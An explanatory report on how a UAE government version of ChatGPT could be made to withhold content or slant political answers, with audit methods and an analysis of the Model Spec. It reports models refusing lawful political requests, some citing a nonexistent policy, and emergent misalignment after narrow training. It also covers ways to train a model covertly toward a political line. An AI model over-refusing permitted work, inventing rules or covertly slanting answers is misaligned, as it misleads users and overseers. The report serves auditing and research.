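What counts as illegal speech can also change. In June 2017, during a diplomatic dispute with Qatar, the UAE's attorney general announced that expressing sympathy for Qatar online could bring 3 to 15 years in prison. The two countries restored relations in January 2021. A model trained to follow the 2017 rule would have kept refusing harmless questions after the dispute ended, and one trained before the announcement would have missed the rule. The ban on contradicting official announcements is even harder to follow, since officials can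 issue new announcements at any time.

Detailed, public case law would help clarify what is forbidden, but much depends on official discretion. Only the attorney general can start a prosecution for offending a foreign country, and the media committee decides how severe a breach is. Two Emirati lawyers labeling the same answers as lawful or unlawful would probably disagree about many of them, and a model trained on their labels would learn an uncertain boundary. A company that fears fines would then have a reason to make the model refuse anything doubtful.

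OpenAI could avoid some of this guesswork by asking the government for a list of forbidden subjects and approved wording. Such a list would be much easier to follow than the law, but it could also be much stricter. Officials could write it without holding a vote, publishing it or having a court review it.

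## How can a model be made to withhold content or follow a political line?

A developer can change what a chatbot says about politics through the model's post-training, the system message, the filters around the model, and the documents the model can look up. A developer can also change the pre-training text, but this matters less here because OpenAI does not retrain its models for individual countries. OpenAI and G42 have not said which methods they would use for the government version, and they could combine the first four.

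| Method | Cost | How the developer reverses it | What an outsider can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on chosen answers | Low to high, depending on how many answers and how much testing | Returns to an earlier version or trains again | Refusals; slant only across many answers |
| System message | Almost nothing | Rewrites it in minutes | The same, unless the text leaks |
| Filters on questions and replies | Low for keywords, moderate for a trained classifier | Switches them off | Often a good deal, such as identical refusals |
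| Control of sources | Low | Changes the list of permitted sources | The sources, if the chatbot cites them |

### The four methods

Engineers can use the same training that teaches a model Emirati vocabulary to teach it which questions to refuse and how to describe the rulers, changing only the sample answers. Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue in *Position* that, for this reason, the techniques developers use to make models safe are also useful to censors. They rate the computing power and expertise needed for this kind of training as moderate to high, though one experiment described below used only 100 examples.

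Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, so the effect can remain when someone rewrites the system message. OpenAI could undo the change by returning to an earlier version, but users of a closed model could not. Anyone with the skill can try to undo it in an open-weight model. Researchers fine-tuned the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 on factual answers to questions it used to refuse. It then refused fewer political questions and could still reason well, according to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026).

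A system message is faster and can have a large effect. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (Bućan, Sočec and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5, on 70 statements from a political quiz. Each model answered every statement ten times with no special instructions and ten times under each of 12 ideological personas, which were paragraphs of 70 to 250 words, for a total of 63,700 responses. The persona explained about 88 percent of the variation in economic answers and 93 percent in social ones, while the choice of model explained less than 3 percent.

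The first two figures are high partly because the researchers chose moderate to extreme personas from across the political spectrum. The third is more informative, since a model that resisted its instructions would have stood out. But the models only had to choose a label from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", which is much easier than maintaining a political line through a long conversation. A short instruction can also go badly wrong. Ball and Hackemann describe how Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler after an update told it to be more "politically incorrect".

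A filter is a keyword list or a smaller model that checks the question before it reaches the main model, or the reply before it reaches the user. If it finds a forbidden subject, it blocks the text or substitutes a prepared message. Keyword lists are easy to build but make crude mistakes. One removed Arabic text containing the word for "customer" from the Jais 3 training data. A trained model should make fewer mistakes, but it takes more work to build and has to run on every message. Users can sometimes see the filtering happen. Ball and Hackemann cite journalists who saw the Chinese model Yi-large write an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal.

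A developer can control a chatbot's sources by limiting its search to approved sites or a ministry's own documents. When the chatbot looks something up, ordinary software finds the pages and passes their text to the model, which uses it to write an answer. The reasons for limiting the search can be innocent, since a chatbot that explains visa rules should rely on official pages.

On its own, controlling a model's sources seems to be a weak way to install a political line. In August 2025, Donald Trump's social network, Truth Social, introduced an AI search tool that runs on Perplexity's technology. Axios' *Truth Social's Perplexity search comes with Trump-friendly media sources* (2025) compared it with Perplexity's public version on seven questions. Fox News was the most common or only source in all seven Truth Social answers, and the two tools had no sources in common, yet most of their answers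 were similar. Days later, *New chatbot on Trump's Truth Social platform keeps contradicting him* (Harwell, 2025) reported that the tool's answers contradicted the president on tariffs and the 2020 election. The Independent reported that the tool called his claim that the election was stolen "baseless". Source control might work better in a country where every permitted outlet leaves out the same facts, but the model would still have what it learned in pre-training.

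Developers can get around this weakness by combining methods. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, made left-leaning and right-leaning fact-checkers from GPT 5.1 by limiting each to partisan news sites and adding a system message with a matching ideology. In experiments with 705 Americans, the chatbots changed how much people trusted headlines, even when the chatbots' verdicts were wrong.

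### Four kinds of altered answer

These methods can produce two kinds of refusal and two kinds of misleading answer. Suppose a user again asks whether the UAE allows political parties, and why. A full answer would cover the rules, the arguments on both sides and the imprisoned petitioners. The replies in the table are invented examples.

| Kind of answer | What it does | Invented reply |
|---|---|---|
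| Refusal with a legal reason | Declines and names the legal restriction | "I can't discuss this here. UAE law restricts statements that could damage the reputation of the state or its system of government." |
| Unexplained refusal | Declines without a reason | "I can't help with that. Is there something else you'd like to know?" |
| Silent omission | Answers, but leaves out important facts or views without notice | "The UAE has no legal political parties. An electoral college elects half of the Federal National Council, and the rulers appoint the rest. Supporters say that parties would divide a small federation." |
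| Slanted account | Uses wording, emphasis or disputed claims to favour one side | "The UAE has no need of parties. Its leaders consult the people directly, which has spared the country the divisions seen elsewhere. A few critics, mostly abroad, disagree." |

A user who gets the legal refusal learns that something is missing and why, so they can look elsewhere. OpenAI promises something similar for global ChatGPT, where each affected response should identify the type of information removed and the reason, without revealing the content. The unexplained refusal could pass for a technical fault. The silent omission is harder to notice because every sentence in the answer is true. The slanted account might annoy a reader who knows the country well, but a newcomer could easily take it as a fair summary.

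A simple filter can only block a reply or substitute a prepared one, so it mostly produces refusals. To omit content or slant an answer, the model has to write a different reply, which usually requires training, a system message or selected sources.

Outsiders need a different test for each kind of withholding. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, looked for prepared refusals by checking whether a model gave identical replies to different questions. They used a second model as a judge to identify refusals that the first had worded itself. To find omissions, they collected descriptions of 2,371 political figures from 14 models. They counted an omission when a model left out a type of crime or achievement that at least 80 percent of the models mentioned.

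By this test, GPT-4o left out a widely reported crime for 9 percent of the 310 figures in one group of developed countries. Short answers also omit facts for ordinary reasons, so one omission is weak evidence of censorship. A pattern of omissions about one government is stronger evidence. So is visible reasoning that mentions sensitive facts missing from the model's answer, which *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found with DeepSeek.

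Slant is easiest to see by comparing a model's answers to matching requests about opposing subjects. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave models such pairs of requests about American politics, for example on socialism and capitalism. An AI judge scored the answers for even treatment of the two sides and for helpfulness. GPT-5.5 scored 38 percent for even treatment and 76 percent for helpfulness. Grok 4.1 Fast, the best of the leading models, scored 47 and 88 percent.

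A similar test for the UAE could ask a chatbot to criticise press laws there and in another monarchy. Standard models already respond unevenly to such requests, so the auditor would have to compare the government version with global ChatGPT, preferably with both built on the same underlying model. Outsiders could not run this test if the government version is only for officials.

Phan and colleagues also reduced the slant of a small open model by rewarding balanced and helpful answers, using about 500 prompts for each goal. The model's score for even treatment rose from 21 to 62 percent, and its helpfulness score rose from 52 to 95 percent. A developer could presumably reward one-sided answers in much the same way, and Ball and Hackemann worry about this kind of dual use.

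### Why a political line is harder than a list

Because a list of banned topics is finite, engineers can ask the model every question on it, check that it refuses, and add a filter for the ones it answers. This is still a lot of work. According to Ball and Hackemann, China's internet regulator reportedly requires developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions that a model must refuse, and 20,000 to 70,000 more to test whether its answers are safe. But a political line also has to cover questions nobody thought to list, such as a request for a joke about ministers or help with a school essay on Gulf history.

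Randomness in a model's output makes a political line harder to enforce, because the same question can get different answers. Suppose a model follows the line 99 percent of the time and its lapses are independent. Someone who asks a question ten times has almost a 10 percent chance of getting at least one answer that departs from the line. If 10,000 people each ask one political question a day, about 100 of them will get such an answer each day. A government that punishes individual posts might not accept that error rate, even though a business might.

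A model's political stance can also change with the wording or language of the prompt. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models on 24 political issues with five ways of prompting. The models kept the same stance across all five in only 118 of the 216 combinations of model and issue, and changing the prompt's language had the largest effect. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) compared 14 languages and found the most libertarian and left-leaning answers in English. A political line that engineers had taught and tested only in Arabic might therefore weaken when an official switched to English, as many in the UAE do every day.

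Models also tend to agree with the person they are talking to. In *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026), answers from OpenAI's GPT 5.4 mini moved towards the opinion in the user's question. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) describes how a model's apparent politics can depend on who seems to be asking. A censor would want to correct this tendency, because otherwise a critic of the rulers would get a more critical answer than a supporter would.

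The political line can also change with foreign policy, as the UAE's did on Qatar. A system message is better suited to positions like these because an operator can rewrite it the same day. However, the personas that Bućan and colleagues used were broad ideologies, and a government's positions on dozens of countries and events would take much longer to write down.

### What narrow training does to other answers

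Training a model to take a political stance on one topic can also shift its stance on others. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this effect in four models. It could save a government much of the work of training a model on each topic separately, but engineers cannot easily control which other topics are affected.

In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) fine-tuned two versions of GPT-4.1, the OpenAI model on which Inception42 and Microsoft built Siraj. They trained one on 200 economics questions with free-market answers and the other on the same questions with left-leaning answers. All the answers were defensible and written in dry academic prose. On subjects absent from the training, including criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste, each model's answers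 shifted in the political direction of its training. The right-leaning version also became more likely to choose "right" when asked which way to turn at a fork in the road.

Graham and colleagues asked the models eight open questions of the form "What do you think about [group]?" The original model never gave an extreme reply. The version trained on free-market economics gave one 28 percent of the time, and another version, trained on 100 answers about music in the voice of a conservative country-music fan, gave one 51 percent of the time. Both versions scored within one percentage point of the original on a standard mathematics test, so a developer who checked only their general ability would have missed the problem.

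When the researchers put five of the economics examples in the original model's system message, its answers on economics moved nearly as far as they had after fine-tuning, but its answers on other subjects moved less. Mixing general-purpose examples into the training data also reduced the shift on other subjects. With equal amounts of general-purpose and economics examples, the left-leaning version kept about half of that shift, and the right-leaning version kept a clear shift in only two of ten categories.

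These results are limited evidence. The same training had a smaller effect on Gemma 3, an open model from Google, and it barely changed GPT-4.1's partisan score on an established set of survey questions. The political experiments also concerned the American left and right. If the effect carries over to Gulf politics, a model trained to defend the UAE's rulers might become more deferential to employers and the police, or more hostile to protest in other countries. No published experiment seems to have tested this.

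Narrow training can also make a model harmful in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In the best-known case, researchers trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it then talked about harming people in reply to unrelated questions. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026). GPT-4o again became misaligned, but only two of the open models did so consistently, and both had more than 200 billion parameters.

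The effect usually appeared late, after a model had mostly learned the coding task. In five of the seven training runs where open models became misaligned, stopping early would have avoided the problem, and the model would still have learned at least 90 percent of the task. The researchers could not stop GPT-4o's training partway, but smaller training steps removed about three quarters of its misalignment.

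Training a model to praise a government is very different from training it to write insecure code, and a careful developer could probably avoid the worst outcomes. The developer would still need to test the model on subjects far from politics, because researchers disagree about why training on one subject affects behaviour on others. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) attributes the effect to a persona that exists inside the model before this training. Blocking the internal signals for this persona during training cut broad misbehaviour from 27.7 percent to zero. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), published four months later, still treats the cause as an open question. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists unintended generalisation as one reason the company's models do not fully follow its rules.

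### Are models harder to control than social media?

Albergotti thinks governments will find AI models much harder to control than social media. He says that models give unpredictable answers, that users sometimes find ways around restrictions, and that some open models are small enough to run on a phone. Opposition parties and dissidents could tune these small models to question authoritarian rulers, then share the models with others.

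The technical part of this argument is sound. At four bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 3.5 gigabytes, which fits on many phones. The smallest K2 Horizon model, which the UAE's own AI university gives away, would take up less than half a gigabyte. A model on a phone can run without an internet connection, so a government cannot filter its answers on the way to the user. The government can block the download site, but people can still copy the file from one another.

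Small models also store less information and make more mistakes, and without an internet connection they can't retrieve news from after their training. Someone looking for uncensored reporting on the UAE would often do better with a foreign news site. A model running on a phone is more useful for questions that a person would rather not send to a company's servers.

Most people probably won't go to this trouble and will use whichever chatbot comes with their phone or job. Albergotti expects plenty of business from people who want to be more productive and have no interest in asking politically sensitive questions. They would encounter a political line only occasionally, perhaps when a summary of the country's history leaves out a trial, and would have little reason to install a second model to check. Civil servants may have no choice at work, because their employer selects the tool.

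Social media is also harder to control than a chatbot in some ways. Millions of people write the posts, and moderators usually have to find forbidden ones after publication. The company can delete a post or show it to fewer people, but it can't quietly rewrite it in the author's name. A chatbot company can influence every answer before anyone reads it. Ball and Hackemann add that a handful of companies, mostly American and Chinese, supply the leading models, so a government has few companies to pressure. It can also ban a company's chatbot if the company refuses to comply.

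Albergotti is probably right that no government can stop every determined user from getting a critical answer. Changing what most people read by default is much easier, and for that purpose a chatbot may give a government more control than social media does. Ball and Hackemann discuss the view that ways around a model's restrictions are a kind of "freedom insurance", like the VPNs people use to get past internet censorship. But people use such workarounds only when they know something is missing, and an answer that silently omits content, unlike a refusal, gives them no reason to look.

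## What happens to answers and to users when a model follows a government's line?

No outsider appears to have tested the government version. The nearest evidence comes from Chinese models, whose developers must follow political rules, and from American models that treat some governments more gently than others, though no government is known to have asked for this.

### Chinese models under Chinese rules

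China wrote its political requirements for AI into a regulation in summer 2023. Pan and Xu report in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* that Article 4 requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion, undermines national unity or harms the country's image. Under Article 17, services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before launch. The internet regulator audits the models and can fine or close companies that don't comply. The UAE has no published equivalent, so a political line in the government version would more likely come from an agreement with the customer.

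Pan and Xu tested four Chinese and five American models from 2023 and 2025 on 145 questions about Chinese politics. They asked most of the models each question in 100 separate conversations. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. No American model refused more than 3 percent of the time.

Some Chinese models also made more errors. About 22 percent of DeepSeek's answers missed the key facts entirely, compared with 6 to 10 percent for OpenAI's models, though BaiChuan and ChatGLM were within OpenAI's range at about 8 percent. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. This could be an ordinary mistake by a model trained on little text about Liu. Another Chinese model's answer to a question about internet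 censorship looks more like a political line, because it said that the government manages the internet lawfully and did not mention the Great Firewall.

The models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the difference between Chinese and American models was much larger. On 30 less sensitive questions, the gap between the two groups mostly disappeared. Both results suggest that the developers restricted the models on purpose, although Pan and Xu say their comparison cannot prove that regulation was the cause.

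BaiChuan's refusals are a useful guide for anyone testing the government version. In their supporting data, Pan and Xu report that the model refused most often on democratic movements, followed by ethnic issues and protests, and seldom on Chinese leaders and their policies. Testers who asked only about the UAE's rulers could therefore miss most of the ways a model follows the government's line. Questions about the 2011 petition or the mass trials would probably reveal more.

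Restrictions can also affect harmless requests. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong. Civil servants might notice this kind of mistake more than any other effect of a political line.

Audits of DeepSeek disagree about how often it refuses to answer. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* found few outright refusals, but the model's answers differed most noticeably from its reasoning when the prompt mentioned the Chinese government or used mobilising language. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work that found censorship in DeepSeek's R1 persisted across languages and passed to models trained on its output. Censorship could spread the same way in the Gulf, where developers already train models on text from other models, as the Jais 3 team did with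 Jais 2.

### Changing only the name of the country

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model that refuses many political questions is following a political line or is just cautious. The study used 216 requests for help with lawful, non-violent political activity, each set in China, in a foreign democracy and in an invented place. Only the city names and the word for the government changed between versions.

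Four Chinese models refused 86.1 percent of the requests set in China, 24.0 percent of those set abroad and 28.5 percent of those set in invented places. Kimi, for example, gave a detailed plan for organising a petition in a Canadian city, but for Chinese cities it directed the user to official channels. American models showed a weaker version of the same pattern, refusing 22.9 percent of the requests about China and almost none of the others.

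The requests also varied in whether they supported the government and whether they only expressed an opinion or involved organising other people. The table gives the Chinese models' refusal rates.

| Request | Supports the government | Opposes the government |
|---|---|---|
| Expresses an opinion | 23.6% | 41.7% |
| Organises other people | 53.7% | 65.7% |

The models refused to help organise supporters of the government more often than they refused to help write criticism of it. Emirati courts have also punished political organising severely, so a cautious government version might refuse such requests too, even from a loyal official who wanted help with a public campaign for a new policy.

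Liu and colleagues then asked the Chinese models to classify the requests instead of helping with them. Three of the four did so without refusing, and they recognised that 95.2 percent of the critical opinions involved no organising. The models could distinguish criticism from mobilisation, but their restrictions covered much of both. The researchers point out that this is a poor outcome even for an authoritarian government, which usually tolerates some criticism because it reveals grievances and failed policies. A ministry whose chatbot avoids all criticism would lose some of that information.

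In Chinese, 23 percent of the models' political answers avoided the request without openly refusing it, compared with only 2 percent in English. An auditor who tested the government version only in English, or counted only explicit refusals, could therefore underestimate how much it withheld.

These refusal rates are probably higher than OpenAI's would be in the UAE, because a Chinese developer that breaks the rules could be shut down in its home market, while OpenAI would risk losing one customer and some investment. The finding more likely to apply to the UAE is that a restricted model can respond differently to questions about its own government than to questions about any other. An auditor can check for this by changing a few words in the prompt.

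### Slant that nobody ordered

American models also refuse some requests for political criticism, although no government is known to have required them to. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2, for *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). It asked them for protest flyers and satirical poems about leaders and governments in ten places. On average, the models refused 34 percent of requests about five countries that punish political criticism, including Saudi Arabia, and 14 percent of requests about five freer places. The board sent every request in English from Australia, where the restrictive countries' laws did not apply.

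The models behind these averages differed widely. A Claude model from Anthropic refused all five requests for a flyer criticising the Saudi crown prince but wrote all five criticising Donald Trump (Osmonbekov, 2026, *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*). Two models, one from Google and one from xAI, refused no flyers or poems. The board did not include the UAE in its sample. The closest comparison there is Saudi Arabia, another Gulf monarchy that imprisons critics.

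Some models refused a request by citing a general policy against criticising named leaders, then criticised leaders of freer countries. As far as the board could tell, no such policy existed. OpenAI has promised notices in global ChatGPT, and if the model writes the legal explanation itself, it could likewise cite a restriction that nobody imposed. Ordinary software that attaches a fixed notice would be more reliable.

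When the models gave opinions, they were more likely to advise against protesting in restrictive countries, usually because of the danger to the user. That can be good advice for someone who might go to prison, and it doesn't necessarily show sympathy for the government. The refusals to write flyers are harder to defend, since people also protest against foreign governments from places where it is safe.

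Training text is one likely source of unintended slant. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched a large public collection of web text of the kind developers use to train models. They found 3.1 million Chinese documents that shared long passages with news the Chinese state had scripted or curated. These made up only 1.64 percent of the Chinese documents, but the share reached 24 percent among those mentioning certain leaders or institutions.

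The researchers then continued pre-training Llama 2, a small open model from Meta, on 6,400 scripted news articles. When asked about China in Chinese, the new version gave a more favourable answer than the original almost 80 percent of the time. Other Chinese news on similar events had a weaker effect, so the state's wording mattered as well as the subject.

The researchers could not retrain commercial models in this way, so they compared the models' answers to the same questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants read unlabelled pairs of GPT-3.5's answers, translated into one language, and picked the answer originally in Chinese as more favourable to China's government 75.3 percent of the time. On subjects unrelated to China, they picked it about half the time. When an AI model judged GPT-4o's answers about China, it picked the one originally in Chinese 84 percent of the time.

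The values of a model's developers may also affect its answers. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) compared the moral judgements in models' answers and found differences between models from different regions, and between the same model's answers in different languages. A difference between the government version's Arabic and English answers would therefore be weak evidence of a political line, because an ordinary model might show one too.

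### What to expect in Arabic

Waight and colleagues also tested 37 countries and found that models were more favourable to governments in the local language where the press was less free. They included only languages with at least 70 percent of their speakers in one country, which excluded every Arab country. If their explanation is right, the effect should be weaker for the UAE, since Arabic training text comes from many governments, some of them hostile to one another. But they also expect consistent wording to increase a state's influence, and Emirati official news is consistently worded because local newspapers often carry the state news agency's reports.

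Localization could strengthen that influence by accident. If engineers trained the government version on ministry websites and Emirati newspapers to teach it local terms and procedures, the model could also learn the official view of politics. A large model already trained on a lot of text about the UAE would probably change less than Llama 2 did, since Llama 2 had been trained on little Chinese text.

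OpenAI's standard models have not simply adopted Gulf governments' positions. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* reports that all nine models tested, including GPT-5, gave the answer that workers in the Gulf monarchies are not treated fairly. Their answers also described the kafala system, which ties a migrant worker's residence to an employer, as abusive, and the blockade of Qatar, which the UAE joined in 2017, as unjustified. None of the prompting methods tested, including asking in Arabic, changed the models' position on the blockade.

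If the government version defended the blockade, then, the Arabic language alone would be unlikely to explain it. But the researchers work at Qatar University, and Qatar preferred the term "blockade", while the UAE and its allies called their action a boycott. A repeat of the test should try both words.

Asking a question in Arabic can also make a model's answer less specific to a country. In *The Alignment Veto* (2025), models gave identical answers for all 14 Arabic-speaking countries on 66.5 percent of questions when asked in Arabic, compared with 46.5 percent in English. A government version with more information about the UAE would therefore answer differently from global ChatGPT even if it followed no political line.

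There is less evidence on the political slant of the Gulf's own models. The technical report *Jais 2* (2026) includes the developers' safety tests, some of which cover regional political issues. The largest Jais 2 model averaged 88.7 on a set of Arabic safety benchmarks, and Falcon-H1-34B, from the Technology Innovation Institute, averaged 87.6. These scores are weak evidence about slant, because a model could plausibly seem safe by never criticising anyone. Tests of cultural fit can have a similar problem. *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026) uses a definition of Arabic "cultural safety" that includes political conflicts as well as religious sensitivities, so an answer that avoids politics might count as culturally appropriate.

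### Can a slanted chatbot change people's minds?

Experiments show that a biased chatbot can shift users' political opinions, at least for a while. In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher et al., 2024), about 300 American Democrats and Republicans talked to a chatbot with a liberal bias, a conservative bias or no added bias. They formed opinions on political topics that most of them knew little about, and divided a city's budget between public services. People tended to move towards the biased chatbot's side, even when it opposed their own party's. Those who said they knew more about AI moved somewhat less, but this correlation doesn't show that a warning would protect people.

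*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports much larger experiments, with almost 77,000 people in Britain, 19 models and 707 political issues. On average, a conversation moved opinions by about 9 points on a 100-point scale. Post-training a model for persuasion increased its effect by up to 51 percent, and changing its instructions increased it by up to 27 percent. A developer could use either method on a national version of ChatGPT. Both methods worked largely by making the model offer more facts and evidence, and the more persuasive models also made more false claims. About two fifths of the effect remained a month later.

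Models may now be more persuasive than professional persuaders, as the title of *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) indicates. But in most of these experiments, the chatbot argued for a position, and the participants had agreed to discuss politics with it. A government chatbot that silently omits a fact makes no argument, so it probably influences each reader less.

Neither experiment took place in a country where people can go to prison for their opinions. Emiratis who answered a survey after using the government version might give the official view whether or not they believed it. Researchers could more easily measure whether they had learned a fact, such as the outcome of a trial, than whether they had changed their minds.

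### Officials are a different audience

If the version is only for government staff, most of its users will already know the official position on sensitive subjects. Their requests will also be mostly administrative, such as summarising a tender or drafting a reply to a complaint, and a political line would not affect many of them. For these users, incomplete information is probably a bigger risk than persuasion.

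Suppose a labour ministry official asks a chatbot for a briefing on why domestic workers leave their employers. A full answer would include unpaid wages, confiscated passports and criticism of the kafala system. A slanted one might blame misunderstandings and dishonest recruitment agents abroad. The official might notice what was left out, but the minister who reads the briefing may not know a chatbot wrote part of it, and could choose the wrong policy as a result. Persuasion experiments don't measure this indirect effect, because they study the person who talks to the chatbot.

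Pan and Xu argue that ordinary users who already know about a sensitive subject often ask about it to test the system and lose little when it refuses, while those who ask because they need the facts lose more. Officials who are new or foreign would be more likely than their colleagues to need the facts.

Global ChatGPT offers some protection, because an official who doubts an answer can ask the same question there. This works better for general questions than for office work, since an official who pasted an internal report into a public service could be breaking the law.

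### A test that could detect a political line

An auditor with access to both products would put the same questions to each in Arabic and English, with the same underlying model if possible and web search switched off. Three kinds of question would cover most of what the earlier studies found:

- Factual questions in neutral wording, such as "Tell me about the 2011 petition". As in Pan and Xu's set, some should be on less sensitive subjects, such as how the Federal National Council works.
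- Requests that differ only in the country, such as a letter criticising housing policy in Abu Dhabi, in another country's capital and in an invented city.
- Office tasks with a known right answer. The auditor could write a report with ten findings, three of them critical of a ministry, ask for a summary of all ten, and count how many of the critical ones remain.

Friendly Gulf states would be poor comparisons for the second kind. Emirati law also punishes people who offend foreign countries, so the government version might protect those states too. A more distant monarchy, a democracy and an invented country would be better comparisons.

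Reviewers who don't know which product wrote an answer would then score how favourable it is to the government in question, from 0 to 100. They should include Emiratis and people from elsewhere, and they should count refusals and evasive replies separately. For each language, the auditor would calculate

political line = (G − C for the UAE) − (G − C for other countries)

Here G is the government version's average score and C is global ChatGPT's. The scores in this example are invented.

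| Language | Product | Questions about the UAE | Questions about other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | Government version | 70 | 55 |
| Arabic | Global ChatGPT | 50 | 50 |
| English | Government version | 58 | 48 |
| English | Global ChatGPT | 45 | 45 |

In Arabic, the government version scores 20 points higher than global ChatGPT on the UAE and 5 points higher on other countries, so the estimated effect of the political line is 15 points. In English, the gaps are 13 and 3 points, so the estimated effect is 10 points. Subtracting the gap for other countries removes the effect of any general politeness in the government version. Comparing the two versions within each language removes any slant that the language already produces in global ChatGPT.

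If global ChatGPT refused 5 percent of sensitive questions and the government version refused 15 percent, the auditor would need about 140 questions per product to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. Repeating each question would help measure randomness in the answers, but it would not replace covering more subjects.

Global ChatGPT is also an imperfect baseline, because OpenAI plans to adapt it to Emirati law. If both products left out the same trial, the comparison would show no difference. The auditor should therefore also ask ChatGPT the questions from an account in another country.

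A positive result would not show that anyone had ordered the political line, since training on official Emirati text could produce a similar one by accident. To tell whether it was deliberate, the auditor would need the training examples and the system message, which OpenAI and G42 have not published.

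## Do OpenAI's own rules allow it?

OpenAI promises that localization will not change the facts ChatGPT presents. That promise covers global ChatGPT, but probably not a version that a government runs for its own staff. OpenAI's rules leave the government fairly free to ask for a one-sided chatbot, unless the result amounts to manipulation, persecution or another use that OpenAI bans everywhere.

The rules are in two documents. The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. The localization statement, which OpenAI published on the day of Semafor's story, explains how the Spec applies to national versions.

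The October 2025 edition of the Spec (OpenAI, 2025) contains the commitments that the localization statement repeats. OpenAI then made two smaller revisions, in December 2025 and August 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list changes on teenagers, false premises and the limits of what a model can do, but none on localization.

The current edition, from 29 October 2026, is a larger rewrite. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents it as a reorganisation around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and called them "philosophically and practically similar". The October 2025 rules on objectivity,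 law and localization therefore probably survive in substance, though OpenAI may have changed their wording or rank.

### Who outranks whom

A chatbot can receive conflicting instructions from OpenAI, from the organisation that runs it and from the person typing. The Spec sorts instructions, including its own rules, into five ranked levels.

| Level | Who sets it | Who can override it | Example from October 2025 |
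|---|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, only through the Spec | Nobody | Don't help manipulate the political views of a targeted group |
| System | OpenAI, through the Spec or a system message | OpenAI | Follow local law, and tell users what it removes |
| Developer | A customer that builds on the model; some defaults in the Spec | OpenAI or the developer | Inform people about legal or medical matters without definitive advice |
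| User | The person typing; some defaults in the Spec | OpenAI, the developer or the user, by explicit instruction | Take an objective point of view; don't lie |
| Guideline | Defaults in the Spec | Any of them, even by implication | Don't avoid a topic because it is controversial |

Until September 2025, the two highest levels, root and system, had equal authority. OpenAI then put the root level above the system level, so its system messages can now override everything except root rules.

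In a hypothetical case, a ministry runs a chatbot on OpenAI's model and counts as the chatbot's developer. The ministry adds a standing instruction to give only the official explanation when someone asks about political parties, and marks it as confidential. An official then asks the chatbot why the UAE has no parties, and asks for the arguments on both sides.

No root-level rule forbids the ministry's instruction unless it counts as manipulation. The system-level rule about local law doesn't help the official either, because Emirati law gives little reason to restrict an agency's internal chatbot. The ministry's instruction then overrides the default of objectivity, which has only user-level authority. It also overrides the official's request for both sides, because developers outrank users, so she gets only the official explanation.

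If she asks whether the chatbot has instructions to leave anything out, it should decline to confirm or deny it. A root rule protects confidential instructions and, in extreme cases, permits the model to lie to protect them. If the instructions were not marked confidential, the model should tell her in broad terms that it cannot give both sides. The ministry can therefore hide the limit from its staff by adding a few words to the instructions.

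OpenAI's examples support this reading. In one, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action (favouring underrepresented groups in areas such as university admissions), and a user asks whether the model believes in it. OpenAI approves of a reply that gives a flat no and then argues against the practice, and disapproves of one that offers to present various perspectives. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the developer's instruction, but says it generally gives developers this freedom.

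### Universal and consumer red lines

Before these detailed rules, the Spec sets out commitments that it calls red-line principles. Some are universal. OpenAI applies them to all deployments of its models, and the localization statement confirms that this includes OpenAI for Countries. Under the universal red lines, OpenAI will not allow its models to be used for:

- severe harms such as violence, terrorism, persecution and mass surveillance
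- "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation", undermining human autonomy, or eroding participation in civic processes.

OpenAI also commits itself to protecting people's privacy when they use its models.

Under the Spec, models should follow local law only in ways consistent with the universal red lines. If an agency asked the government version to search its employees' messages for signs of disloyalty to the rulers, the model should therefore refuse, even though the penal code punishes public declarations of disloyalty.

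The consumer red lines are stricter, but OpenAI commits to them only for products it offers directly to the public, such as global ChatGPT. Under these red lines, people should have easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information and be able to learn the important rules behind the model's behaviour. Localization should also never override anything in the Spec above the guideline level, except to comply with the law.

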